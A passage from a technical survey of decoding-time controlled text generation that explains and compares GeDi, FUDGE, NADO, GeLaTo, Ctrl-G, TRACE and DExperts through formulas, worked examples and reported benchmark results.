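L_g = −(1/T) · log P(x₁…x_T | c)

A model can do well on this loss and still be a weak classifier. Most words in a film review are about equally likely whether the reviewer liked the film or not, so the model gains little by paying close attention to the code. GeDi's training therefore adds a discriminative loss, L_d, which is high when Bayes' rule assigns the text to the wrong class:

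L_d = −log P(c | x₁…x_T)

The full objective is a weighted sum of the two, averaged over the training texts:

L = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary class-conditional training, and lower values put more emphasis on telling the classes apart. Krause and colleagues report that the combined loss produced much better classifiers than generative training alone and made the guidance more effective.

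The generative term is still needed because L_d depends only on the total evidence in a complete text. A model could minimize L_d by placing that evidence on any tokens, even the final full stop. Requiring the model to predict each word realistically makes it more likely that the evidence falls on words like "great" and "awful", where a method that steers token by token can use it.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, summarise the classical result for simple linear models, which is that generative classifiers need fewer examples but discriminative ones make fewer errors when data are plentiful. In their tests on transformers, the pattern varied with the architecture and training method. The classical result suggests why a mixture of the two kinds of training might suit GeDi, but it doesn't determine λ.

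### Positive and negative book text

Krause and colleagues tested whether the film-review bias cancels by training a guiding model on IMDb film reviews and giving it 50 passages from books to continue. Human judges rated how positive each continuation was and how much it resembled text from a book.

GPT2-XL, guided by this small model, wrote text that the judges found about as book-like as its unsteered output, and the tone of the text moved strongly in the requested direction. The small model mostly produced film reviews when it wrote the continuations itself. CTRL had a similar weakness because it had learned sentiment from Amazon product reviews, and it gave little control over the tone of a story.

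One prompt has a woman named Tracy welcoming visitors to her office. When the small model generated text on its own with the positive code, it dropped the scene after a couple of sentences and switched to a movie review. The narrator says "i've been thinking about this movie", claims to have seen it the night before, and praises Jennifer Aniston. In the guided GPT2-XL output, Tracy opens her laptop and plans a trip to New York, where "everyone is very welcoming of each other". That story also loses its thread, when the narrator turns out to be a former Mormon discussing family relationships, but it doesn't turn into a review.

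GPT2-XL is more than four times the size of the guiding model, which could explain some of the difference in quality. The size difference can't easily explain the change of genre, because a small GPT-2 that hasn't been trained on reviews has no particular tendency to write them. The result is good evidence that contrasting two codes carries over to a new kind of text better than conditioning on one.

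The guided samples also retain knowledge that would not have come from the reviews. Given a prompt about a machine-learning paper, GPT2-XL wrote positively about it and correctly described Andrew Ng as a computer scientist at Stanford. But it also invented his praise for the paper and garbled the meaning of "feature selection", errors that steering toward a positive tone does not prevent.

### Topics the model never saw in training

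Topic control has more than two classes, and running the guiding model once for each becomes slow as topics are added. Krause and colleagues instead treated each topic as a yes-or-no question. The wanted code is "true" followed by the topic's name, and the unwanted code is "false" followed by the same name. During training, an article about dinosaurs could appear after "true science" and also after "false" with the name of another topic. The guiding model then needs only two runs per token, regardless of the number of topics.

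To control topic, GeDi used a class-conditional language model trained on news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Human judges found that it controlled the topic of GPT-2's text well and that the writing stayed high in quality.

A topic's name is an ordinary word in the control code, so a user can also enter a topic that was never a training label. Given "climate" and the opening "In a shocking finding", the guided model wrote a news story about the oceans becoming more acidic. Krause and colleagues think this works because the guiding model starts as a pretrained GPT-2, whose word vectors already place "climate" near related words. Training on the four topics teaches the model how to use a name that follows "true" or "false", and it can apply this to other names it saw in pretraining. This should work less well for topics with ambiguous or rare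 names.

Both PPLM and GeDi can steer toward a new topic without additional training, but PPLM needs a list of words for the topic and GeDi needs only one. For most other attributes, GeDi needs a newly trained model.

### Independent tests of control and fluency

Later tests by other researchers confirm that GeDi controls sentiment and topic strongly. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts and scored sentiment and topic with three classifiers each. On average, the classifiers detected the requested sentiment in 91.2 percent of GeDi's texts and the requested topic in 84.0 percent. PPLM scored 73.8 and 72.1 percent, but its topic score covers only science and technology, the easiest topic across the systems, while GeDi's covers all four topics.

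GeDi scored almost perfectly on negative sentiment, but its positive-sentiment score was lower and depended heavily on the classifier. Its overall sentiment score was 95 percent or more with two classifiers and 81 percent with the third. When Lorandi and Belz tested the third classifier on ordinary reviews, it recognised only 73 percent of the positive ones, so classifier error may explain part of GeDi's apparent weakness. The topic scores may be biased in GeDi's favour, because all three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, which also supplied GeDi's four categories. A system that separates "world" from "business" differently would lose points even if its text were clearly on topic.

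GeDi did less well on fluency. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other methods, with GPT-2 medium as the base model, and had three people rate 100 texts per task from 1 to 5. In the sentiment test, a classifier found the right sentiment in 94.2 percent of GeDi's texts and 69.1 percent of PPLM's, but GeDi's perplexity was 169.9, compared with 34.9 for PPLM. The raters gave GeDi 2.60 for fluency and PPLM 3.56. On topic control, GeDi's accuracy was 94.3 percent, but its fluency rating was only 2.42.

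These scores are hard to reconcile with the good writing that judges saw in the original experiments. One likely reason is how the tokens were chosen. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token after applying a repetition penalty, while Zhong and colleagues sampled from the 200 most probable tokens, which gives unlikely words more chance to appear. Zhong and colleagues were also comparing GeDi with their own method, but Lorandi and Belz, who had no competing system in the comparison, also measured fairly high perplexity for GeDi, at 98.9 for sentiment and 112.4 for topic.

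Zhong and colleagues attribute the damage to the class probabilities assigned to grammatical words. After "The painting", suppose that "good" has a probability of 0.1 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, while "of" has 0.03 and 0.05. The class probabilities are then 0.91 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", so the classifier scores "good" higher even though "The painting good" is ungrammatical. With ω = 5, "of" has to be more than 80 times as likely as "good" in the base model for the two to be equally likely after weighting.

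To fix this, they replace each probability p from the guiding models with −1/ln(p) before comparing the codes. This keeps the order of the words but narrows the gaps, and the class probabilities become 0.67 and 0.46. At the same ω, "of" then needs to be only about six times as likely. In their sentiment test, the method reached 96.8 percent accuracy with a perplexity of 26.7 and a fluency rating of 3.96. It also used a different kind of guiding model from GeDi's, so the adjustment may not account for all of the improvement.

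GeDi's filter further concentrates probability on a few tokens, which tends to make individual samples better but less varied. Krause and colleagues chose the most probable token for every system, partly because ordinary sampling would have given GeDi an unfair advantage in quality. Their ratings therefore cover one text per prompt and are little evidence of the range of texts GeDi can write. Lorandi and Belz found that GeDi did well on the usual measure of variety, with 62.8 percent of word pairs in its sentiment texts distinct, the highest share of any system in that test. The repetition penalty probably helped, and odd combinations of words also raise this measure.

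### What GeDi requires

The guiding model and the base model must use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because GeDi multiplies their outputs entry by entry and each entry must stand for the same token in both. GPT-2 models of all sizes meet this requirement because they share one vocabulary. A base model with a different vocabulary needs a new guiding model, even if the attribute and the training data stay the same.

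Training also requires labelled text for both classes, because GeDi works by contrasting them. Film reviews come with ratings that can serve as labels, and in a news collection, an article about sport can serve as an example of text that isn't about business. For a style such as formal writing, someone has to collect informal text too, preferably on the same subjects. If the formal examples were all legal documents and the informal ones all chat messages, the difference in subject would not cancel out, and GeDi would steer toward law as well as formality.

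## FUDGE and NADO: predicting whether the finished text will have the attribute

GeDi scores unfinished text by comparing the probabilities that the same language model assigns to it under two control codes. FUDGE ("future discriminators for generation") instead trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from a prefix, whether the finished text will have the attribute. NADO, which followed a year later, makes the same prediction and learns it from the base model's own output.

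### What a prefix is likely to become

Suppose a model is about to write the first token of a comment, and the desired attribute is "clean", meaning free of insults. The model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Neither token is offensive, but when the model continues as usual, 50 percent of the comments that begin with A are clean, compared with 90 percent of those that begin with B.

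A classifier that judges only the words so far gives A and B the same score, so multiplying by its output leaves the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The token-by-token form of Bayes' rule requires a different quantity, the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. With its denominator written out, the rule is:

p(x_i | x_{1:i−1}, a) = p(x_i | x_{1:i−1}) · P(a | x_{1:i}) / P(a | x_{1:i−1})

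Here x_{1:i} is the text up to and including the candidate token x_i. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can omit it and rescale the products to sum to 1. In the example, P(a | x_{1:i}) is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B.

| First token | Base model | Comments that end up clean | Judging the present | Predicting the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45 |
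| B | 0.4 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.66 ≈ 0.55 |

A classifier that judges only the text so far could still block an insult when the model is about to write it. But even if it caught every insult, 60 percent of the comments would begin with A instead of 45 percent, and in many of them the model would have to abruptly avoid an insult that the sentence had been leading up to.

### FUDGE: a classifier trained on every prefix

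Yang and Klein train FUDGE's classifier on texts that have one label each, such as formal or informal. They turn each text of n tokens into n training examples, one for each prefix, all with the complete text's label. If seven of the ten training reviews that open with "I expected to hate this film" are favourable, the classifier's best prediction for that opening is 0.7. It therefore learns an average over the possible endings, and nobody has to label unfinished sentences.

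The classifier still has to score each candidate separately. FUDGE limits the computation by using a small network and scoring only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. All other tokens get a probability of zero, even one that would guarantee the attribute. In a test on topic control, this limit reduced performance only slightly. Texts contained an average of 0.54 distinct topic words from a held-out list when the classifier scored 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400.

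FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, so it also works when gradients are unavailable, as with the GPT-3 API at the time. It generated 420 topic-controlled texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

To combine attributes, the program adds their log-probabilities to the base model's logits:

log p(x_i | x_{1:i−1}) + log P(a₁ | x_{1:i}) + log P(a₂ | x_{1:i}) + …

This is correct if the attributes are independent of each other given the prefix. A user could multiply the classifier's terms by a constant to steer harder, but Yang and Klein chose not to because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

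### Couplets, topics and formal translations

FUDGE relies on this addition to complete Shakespeare's couplets, which unsteered GPT-2 never managed. It uses separate predictors for iambic metre, rhyme and ending a sentence. Yang and Klein trained all three on 10 million passages generated by the base model, GPT2-Medium. Those passages contained essentially no correct couplets.

FUDGE completed 44 percent of the couplets correctly, compared with 21 percent for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and none for PPLM. PPLM's predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, perhaps because GPT-2's last hidden layer, which they take as input, holds little usable information about sound. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45 percent because the automatic checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.

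One of the successful lines, written to rhyme with "fear", is "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." "Clear" would have made sense and rhymed right after "That's", the seventh syllable, but the line would have been two syllables short, so "pretty" fills the gap. The strict form reduced quality, with perplexity rising from 44.3 for the unsteered model to 70.9.

Yang and Klein point out that a program like Hafez can write verse without predicting how the line will continue. It rejects any word that breaks the metre or rhyme as soon as it comes up, and could in principle succeed every time. This method only works for rules a program can check word by word, so it can't control attributes like topic and formality.

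For topics, FUDGE starts from the same word lists as PPLM. Its predictor takes a prefix and a listed word w, and estimates whether w will appear in the rest of the text. A text doesn't need all N words on the list to be on topic, so the program adds a scaled-down sum to each candidate's logit:

(λ/N) · Σ log P(w_j appears later | x_{1:i})

With λ = 4, this is what the adjustment would be, on average, if four words drawn at random from the list had to appear. In one text about space, the model wrote "a mysterious ship", which is not on the list but leads easily to the listed word "Earth".

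Human judges marked 74 percent of FUDGE's texts as on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's. Yang and Klein took the PPLM texts from samples its developers had provided and did not rerank them. Fluency was about equal, at 4.16 out of 5 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. FUDGE's lead was smaller on the automatic count of held-out topic words, at 0.59 to 0.48, and the two methods were level on this measure in the later PiLM experiments.

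The comparison with weighted decoding gives clearer evidence of the value of looking ahead, because both methods use the same word list and change only the output probabilities. The weighted decoder raises the logit of every listed word by a fixed amount. Judges found 49 percent of its texts on topic, compared with 75 percent for FUDGE, and rated their fluency at 2.50, compared with 4.21. The weighted decoder often just repeated words from the list.

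The third task was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. Yang and Klein scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely their wording matches reference translations, and with the average probability a classifier gave that they were formal. FUDGE raised the formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 and barely changed BLEU, from 22.03 to 22.18. Many of the changes were small, such as capitalising a first letter or turning "Ah, in my, in England" into "Ah, in England".

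A pipeline that translated the text and then rewrote the output in a formal style reached a formality score of 0.97, but its BLEU score fell to 9.63 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. FUDGE reweights the translation model's own candidates, which keeps the output close to the Spanish source but limits how formal it can become.

### NADO: learning from the base model's own samples

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, start from an oracle, a function C that takes a finished text and returns 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. C can be a simple program that looks for required words or a trained classifier with a yes-or-no output. They then define the expected success of a prefix:

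R(x_{1:i}) = the probability that the base model's completion of x_{1:i} will satisfy C

In the example, R(A) is 0.5 and R(B) is 0.9. For the empty prefix, written ∅, R is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.66, so 66 percent of the model's comments are clean. Researchers in reinforcement learning would call R a value function, and later methods train similar functions on numerical rewards.

The ideal output distribution removes the texts that fail and rescales the rest:

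q*(x) = p(x) · C(x) / R(∅)

Rejection sampling with a yes-or-no test gives the same distribution. It is also the smallest possible change to the base model, since any distribution q that never produces a failing text satisfies

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q*) + log(1 / R(∅))

The last term is fixed, and KL(q ‖ q*) is zero only when q equals q*. (Meng and colleagues write the divergence the other way round, as KL(p ‖ q), which is infinite for any q that excludes some of the base model's texts. The solution they give is the one that minimises KL(q ‖ p).)

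To sample from q* one token at a time, the program uses this rule:

q*(x_i | x_{1:i−1}) = p(x_i | x_{1:i−1}) · R(x_{1:i}) / R(x_{1:i−1})

This gives 0.6 · 0.5 / 0.66 ≈ 0.45 for A and 0.4 · 0.9 / 0.66 ≈ 0.55 for B, the same numbers as before. Multiplying the rule over a whole text cancels every intermediate R and leaves p(x) · R(x) / R(∅), where R(x) equals C(x) because the text is finished.

FUDGE and NADO therefore estimate the same quantity, written P(a | x_{1:i}) in FUDGE's formula and R(x_{1:i}) in NADO's, but they estimate it differently. For NADO, the base model writes many texts, the oracle labels each one, and a small network learns to predict the label from every prefix. This needs no labelled text beyond any used to build the oracle. The network outputs estimates for every possible next token at once, so NADO doesn't need the top-200 shortcut, and generation takes at most about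 twice as long as with the base model alone.

### Keeping the estimates consistent

The true R has a property that the network's estimates may lack. The success rate of a prefix must equal the average success rate after one more token:

R(x_{1:i−1}) = Σ p(x_i | x_{1:i−1}) · R(x_{1:i})

If the network estimated R(A) as 0.5, R(B) as 0.9 and R(∅) as 0.8, the estimates would be inconsistent, because the first two imply that R(∅) is 0.66. NADO adds a regulariser to the training loss, a term that penalises such gaps. It treats each side of the equation as a coin's probability of heads and measures the KL divergence between the two coins' distributions.

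Meng and colleagues justify this term with an error bound. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true R, the divergence between the ideal distribution and NADO's output is less than (2L + 2) · ln δ for a text of L tokens. If the estimates are also perfectly consistent, small errors don't accumulate over the text, and the divergence is less than 2 · ln δ at any length. For a 20-token text with errors of up to 10 percent (δ = 1.1), the first bound is about 4.0 and the second about 0.19.

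The bound concerns relative errors, so absolute errors must be very small when success is unlikely. If the true value of R is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, the absolute error is tiny, but δ is at least 2.

### Required words and formality

In the CommonGen test, a model receives three to five words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive", and must write a natural sentence containing all of them in any form. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one of their base models, a GPT2-Large, on sentences of this kind without showing it the required words. It used 8.5 percent of those words by chance, and 96.1 percent with NADO.

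Much of that gain came from a warm-up stage that trained the NADO network directly on sentences satisfying the requirement, which alone reached 79.7 percent. A base model that had already learned to take the words as input used 87.0 percent of them unaided and 97.1 percent with NADO, and BLEU rose from 23.5 to 30.8. Human ratings improved less, from 2.37 to 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 3, where sentences written by humans scored 2.56.

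On formal translation, NADO reached a BLEU score of 21.04 and a formality score of 0.53. With the same translation model, FUDGE scored 17.96 and 0.51, and the model alone scored 16.98 and 0.45. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference between NADO and FUDGE to a mismatch in the kind of text involved, since FUDGE's formality classifier was trained on posts from a question-and-answer site, while the translation model was producing transcribed conversations.

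This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other differences between the two methods. NADO's network is of a different kind from FUDGE's classifier and also receives the Spanish sentence, which the classifier does not. The criticism applies only to this task, because FUDGE's predictors for couplets and topics learned from the base model's samples, as NADO's do.

### Where the prediction goes wrong

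Rare attributes are hard to learn from samples. If one text in a thousand satisfies the oracle, 10,000 samples contain about ten successes, and a network that predicts nearly zero for every prefix will almost always be right. Such a network would be useless for steering, which depends on the ratios between small probabilities. For example, a token that raises the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002 should become twice as likely.

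*DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows that the training signal is also very noisy in this situation. When a text succeeds, the gradient of the loss with respect to the estimate R has size 1/R. If R is 0.001, a single success pushes the estimate up with a gradient of size 1,000, while each of the many failures pushes it down with a gradient of about 1. Training therefore makes a large, sudden update whenever a success appears.

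Meng and colleagues address this by letting a partly trained NADO steer the sampling, so that more texts succeed, and weighting each text so that the average still reflects the base model. Even on CommonGen, the original method needed many samples. In the DiNADO paper's tests, NADO covered 85.1 percent of the required words when trained on two samples per set of words and 97.6 percent with 32. DiNADO weights each distinct sample by its probability under the base model and learns the relative scores of the candidate tokens separately from their overall scale. It covered 96.7 percent with four samples.

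One version of DiNADO makes the estimates exactly consistent by construction, as the tighter error bound requires. It scored 28.9 BLEU, below the original NADO's 30.8. Lu and colleagues explain that if the estimate for the empty prefix is too high, exact consistency passes the error on to later tokens, where R can exceed 1. The bound assumes that the estimates are accurate, and forcing consistency can make accuracy harder to achieve.

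The classifier's predictions can also be wrong when its training text differs from what the base model writes. A classifier trained on human comments learns how people finish a prefix. Suppose 80 percent of human comments that begin with A are clean, but still only 50 percent of the model's are. The products become 0.48 for A and 0.36 for B, so the steered model begins with A 57 percent of the time instead of the correct 45 percent. Training on the model's own samples avoids this error, but each new base model then needs new samples and a newly trained network.

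Adding log-probabilities gives the wrong joint probability when attributes depend on each other. If half of the completions of a prefix are about politics and half are polite, the chance of getting both is 0.5 when the two halves are the same and zero when they don't overlap. FUDGE's formula gives 0.25 in both cases. Metre and rhyme are probably close to independent, but the words on a topic list are not, since "planet" makes "orbit" more likely. Yang and Klein acknowledge that the independence assumption may be imperfect for topic words.

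### Computing the future with a simpler model

R is hard to calculate because a language model's next token can depend on everything before it, so every possible continuation needs its own calculation. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a much simpler model of text that makes the sum easy. At each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The current state determines how likely each token and each next state is, and nothing else about the past affects the future. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of the text, computing the chance of success from each state at each position without listing any continuations. Researchers call models that allow such exact calculations tractable.

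Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, used this to build GeLaTo. They sampled text from a fine-tuned GPT2-Large and trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states to imitate it. At generation time, GPT-2 supplies the next-token probabilities, and the HMM supplies the probability that the required words will all appear:

p(x_i | x_{1:i−1}, a) ∝ p_LM(x_i | x_{1:i−1}) · P_HMM(a | x_{1:i})

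The HMM is trained without reference to the requirement, so the same one works for any set of words, whereas FUDGE and NADO need new training for a new type of constraint. GeLaTo also guarantees that the text meets the requirement, because it gives zero probability to any token that would make this impossible. On CommonGen, all of its sentences contained every required word, compared with 88.8 percent for NADO, and its BLEU score was 34.0, compared with NADO's 30.8. Human judges saw little difference, rating GeLaTo at 2.60 overall and NADO at 2.54.

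*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ctrl-G, which extends GeLaTo to any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a text token by token, moves between a limited number of states, and then accepts or rejects the text. It can check for a phrase, a word count or a fixed ending, and users can combine several such rules. Ctrl-G's backward calculation covers every pair of an HMM state and an automaton state.

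Zhang and Kung's team compared Ctrl-G with guidance, a program that only blocks tokens that would make a rule impossible to satisfy. The task was to write a sentence ending in "in the park". With guidance, the model produced rambling text about a suspect's silhouette, with the phrase attached to "heavily secured." With Ctrl-G, it wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Both outputs satisfy the rule, but only Ctrl-G raised the probability of early words that lead naturally to a park.

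They also tested Ctrl-G on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to insert text into stories, using given phrases or keeping to a given length. Ctrl-G met every constraint, while GPT-4, which received the constraints as instructions, met 36 percent. Human judges rated the quality of Ctrl-G's insertions at 3.67 out of 5 and GPT-4's at 3.44, although GPT-4 was better at simply continuing a story. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) applies the same rule to output formats, so the prompt can leave out formatting instructions.

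No automaton can check whether a text is polite or toxic. TRACE, from Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, handles such attributes with a classifier simple enough for the HMM calculation. The classifier gives every token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text:

P(a | x) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(x_n)

Let V_t(z) be the expected product of the weights still to come when the HMM is in state z at position t. It equals 1 at the end of the text, and the program computes the earlier values backwards:

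V_t(z) = Σ_{z′} p(z′ | z) · [Σ_x p(x | z′) · w(x)] · V_{t+1}(z′)

These values don't depend on the prompt, so the program computes them once and stores them. During generation, it only updates the probability of each hidden state after every token. The estimate for a prefix is the product of its token weights, multiplied by the average of V over the hidden states.

Suppose the HMM has a calm state, where V is 0.95, and a heated state, where V is 0.45. If A leads to the heated state 90 percent of the time, its score is 0.9 · 0.45 + 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.5. If B leads to the calm state 90 percent of the time, its score is 0.9. These scores equal the values of R in the example if A and B themselves have a weight of 1.

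The classifier is crude. No weight exceeds 1, so "not" can't cancel the penalty for "stupid", and Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity more accurately. TRACE still produced less toxic text than FUDGE and GeDi in their comparison. They take this as a sign that an exact calculation over possible continuations can make up for a weak classifier. But the methods also differ in other ways, including a transformation of the toxicity scores that makes TRACE's training targets stricter, so the comparison doesn't show how much the exact calculation contributes.

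Generation with TRACE takes about 1.1 times as long as with the base model alone, and training a classifier for a new attribute takes about ten seconds. Training the HMM takes much more work, but it is done only once for each base model. Weng and colleagues trained the HMM for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on 10 million samples. An HMM trained on 1 million samples gave slightly weaker control.

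The calculation is exact only for the futures that the HMM predicts. An HMM must summarize a prefix in its hidden states, so it can lose an early detail that GPT-2 would use later. Such differences affect the generated text, which improved in GeLaTo's experiments as the HMM approximated GPT-2 more closely.

TRACE also combines attributes differently from FUDGE. It multiplies the classifiers' weights for each token before averaging over the possible futures, so it can distinguish a prefix whose political continuations are polite from one whose political continuations are rude, as far as the HMM represents the difference. When Weng and colleagues used TRACE to generate text that was both political and non-toxic, it controlled each attribute about as well as it had separately. But the two attributes were not significantly opposed in their data, so the experiment did not test the case in which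 FUDGE's simple addition would do worst.

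## DExperts: combining a base model with an expert and an anti-expert

DExperts (short for "decoding-time experts") steers a base model using the next-token predictions of two small language models. Liu and colleagues fine-tune one, the expert, on text with the wanted attribute and the other, the anti-expert, on text with the unwanted attribute. DExperts raises a token's probability if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and lowers it if the expert assigns a lower one. GeDi, FUDGE and NADO instead estimate the probability that a text has, or will have, the attribute, and multiply the base model's predictions by that probability.

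### Products of experts

A mixture combines the predictions of several models by averaging their probabilities, while a product of experts multiplies the probabilities and rescales the result to sum to 1. Hinton (2002) points out in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* that a product, unlike a mixture, can be sharper than the models in it, so each expert can specialise in one requirement. In his example of modelling sentences, one expert could ensure that the tenses agree and another that the verb matches its subject.

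In the film example, suppose the expert is a model of favourable reviews with the same probabilities that GeDi's guiding model had under the wanted code, including 0.40 for "cinematic". An equal mixture of the base model and this expert would give "cinematic" a probability of 0.20, although the base model gives it zero. In the product, "cinematic" stays at zero and "awful" falls to 0.04, because one low probability is enough to make a word unlikely. But "fine" rises to 0.70 and "great" only to 0.25, so multiplying by the expert alone does little to make the text positive.

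DExperts also divides by the anti-expert's probabilities. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is:

P̃(next token | prefix) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The control strength α sets how much the difference between the two small models counts. Each logit equals the log-probability of its token plus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and softmax removes such constants. The formula is therefore equivalent to:

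P̃(next token | prefix) ∝ P · (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) gives this derivation of the same formula but uses the formula for a different purpose. Hinton's definition allows any positive function as a factor, so 1/P⁻ is allowed even though it is not a probability distribution.

| Next token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | α = 1 | α = 2 |
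|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| awful | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1/9 | 0.01 | <0.01 |
| cinematic | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, give α a more precise meaning. They prove that a weighted sum of log-probabilities solves an optimisation problem, which for DExperts is to find the distribution P̃ that minimises:

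KL(P̃ ‖ P) + α · KL(P̃ ‖ P⁺) − α · KL(P̃ ‖ P⁻)

The result should stay close to the base model while moving toward the expert and away from the anti-expert, and α sets the weight of the last two aims relative to the first. The proof requires the weights to have a positive sum. DExperts meets this requirement because its weights are 1, α and −α, which always sum to 1.

Hinton's product applies to complete sequences, and sampling from it is hard. DExperts instead multiplies and rescales at each token, which only requires a sum over the vocabulary. The resulting distribution over complete texts generally differs from the one obtained by multiplying the models' probabilities for those texts.

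### How the weights differ from GeDi's

With the same numbers, GeDi gives "great" a probability of 0.39 at ω = 1 and 0.56 at ω = 2, compared with 0.77 and 0.97 for DExperts. GeDi multiplies each token's probability by a class probability, here 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. DExperts multiplies it by the corresponding odds, 9, 1 or 1/9, so even at α = 1 it shifts the probabilities more than Bayes' rule would.

The methods also use the prefix differently. If the expert and anti-expert model the two classes accurately, their ratio for a token is the change in the odds that the token causes:

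P⁺(token | prefix) / P⁻(token | prefix) = odds after the token / odds before it

In the earlier example of a long, favourable text, adding "awful" cut the odds ninefold but left GeDi's unscaled class probability close to 1. DExperts uses only the ninefold drop, so it discourages "awful" as strongly as it would at the start of the text. It therefore doesn't need GeDi's length normalisation, but it steers at full strength even when the text is already positive enough.

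If the text so far is very negative, with odds of 1 to 3,300, the class probabilities after "great", "fine" and "awful" are about 0.0027, 0.0003 and 0.00003. These are in nearly the same proportions as 9, 1 and 1/9, so GeDi without length normalisation would make almost the same choice as DExperts at equal control strength.

### Truncating before steering

The ratio in DExperts has no upper limit, whereas GeDi's class probability can't exceed 1. Suppose the base model gives some nonsensical token a probability of one in a million, the expert gives it one in 10,000, and the anti-expert one in 100 million. The token is too rare in the two small models' training data for these estimates to be reliable, but their ratio is 10,000. At α = 2, the token would have a probability of about 86 percent in the film example. With GeDi at ω = 2, its probability would be about three in a million.

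*Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which also scores tokens by the difference between two models, reports that the token "NetMessage" can score highly in a context where it makes no sense.

DExperts prevents this by truncating the base model's distribution first. It finds the base model's nucleus at a 90 percent threshold and sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. It then adds the experts' logits and samples from the result without truncating again. The experts can reorder the tokens in the nucleus but can't bring back a token from outside it.

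Truncating the base model's distribution before applying the experts protects fluency but limits control, because it can remove a word like "great" whose probability the experts would have raised. This problem is likely to be worst when the prompt is hostile and the base model assigns high probability to hostile continuations.

### Why the anti-expert needs an expert

It might seem enough to subtract a model of the unwanted text. Liu and colleagues tested this variant by using the base model as its own expert:

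P̃(next token | prefix) = softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

The formula compares the base model with the anti-expert, which differ in more than the attribute. An anti-expert trained on hostile film reviews also learns how reviewers write. In the film example, it gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.40, which leaves less for the other words. At α = 1, "awful" still has a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.01 when the expert is included, and the neutral word "fine" has a ratio of 1.7 instead of 1. If the base model gave "cinematic" a small probability, the formula would reduce it about as much as it would for a hostile word.

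With an expert trained on favourable reviews, the reviewing style appears in both z⁺ and z⁻ and largely cancels, as in GeDi. Liu and colleagues applied the same principle to detoxification, training the expert and anti-expert on comments from the same source so that they would differ mainly in toxicity. They don't claim that the "non-toxic" expert is free of social biases.

The "union" operator from Dekoninck and colleagues also limits the side effects of subtraction. It lowers only the tokens that the unwanted model considers more likely than the base model does, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. They tested it on replies to toxic messages from the forum 4chan, with a language model prompted to be toxic as the unwanted model. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, ordinary subtraction gave a toxicity score of 0.208 and a perplexity of 12.7, while the union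 operator gave 0.201 and 11.1. The operator doesn't remove the difference in style, however, because words typical of the unwanted model's training text still lose probability.

### Steering sentiment with film reviews

Liu and colleagues tested sentiment control with GPT-2 Large as the base model. They trained the positive model on 4,963 favourable film reviews and the negative model on 4,650 unfavourable ones, averaging about 23 tokens each. On one graphics card, the smallest models took about half a minute each to train and the largest about three minutes. The same pair of models steers in both directions, with α = 3.2 for positive text and α = −3.2 for negative text.

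The prompts were the openings of sentences from web pages, so most were unrelated to films. Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 continue each prompt 25 times and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. They labeled a prompt neutral if 12 or 13 continuations were positive, negative if none were, and positive if 24 or 25 were. For the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from", DExperts' negative continuation begins "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent and artificial", which does not read like a film review.

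The table gives the share of continuations that the classifier labelled positive when each method was steering toward positive text.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| Anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.8 |
| Further pretraining on positive web text | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.5 |
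| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| DExperts, small experts | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.1 |
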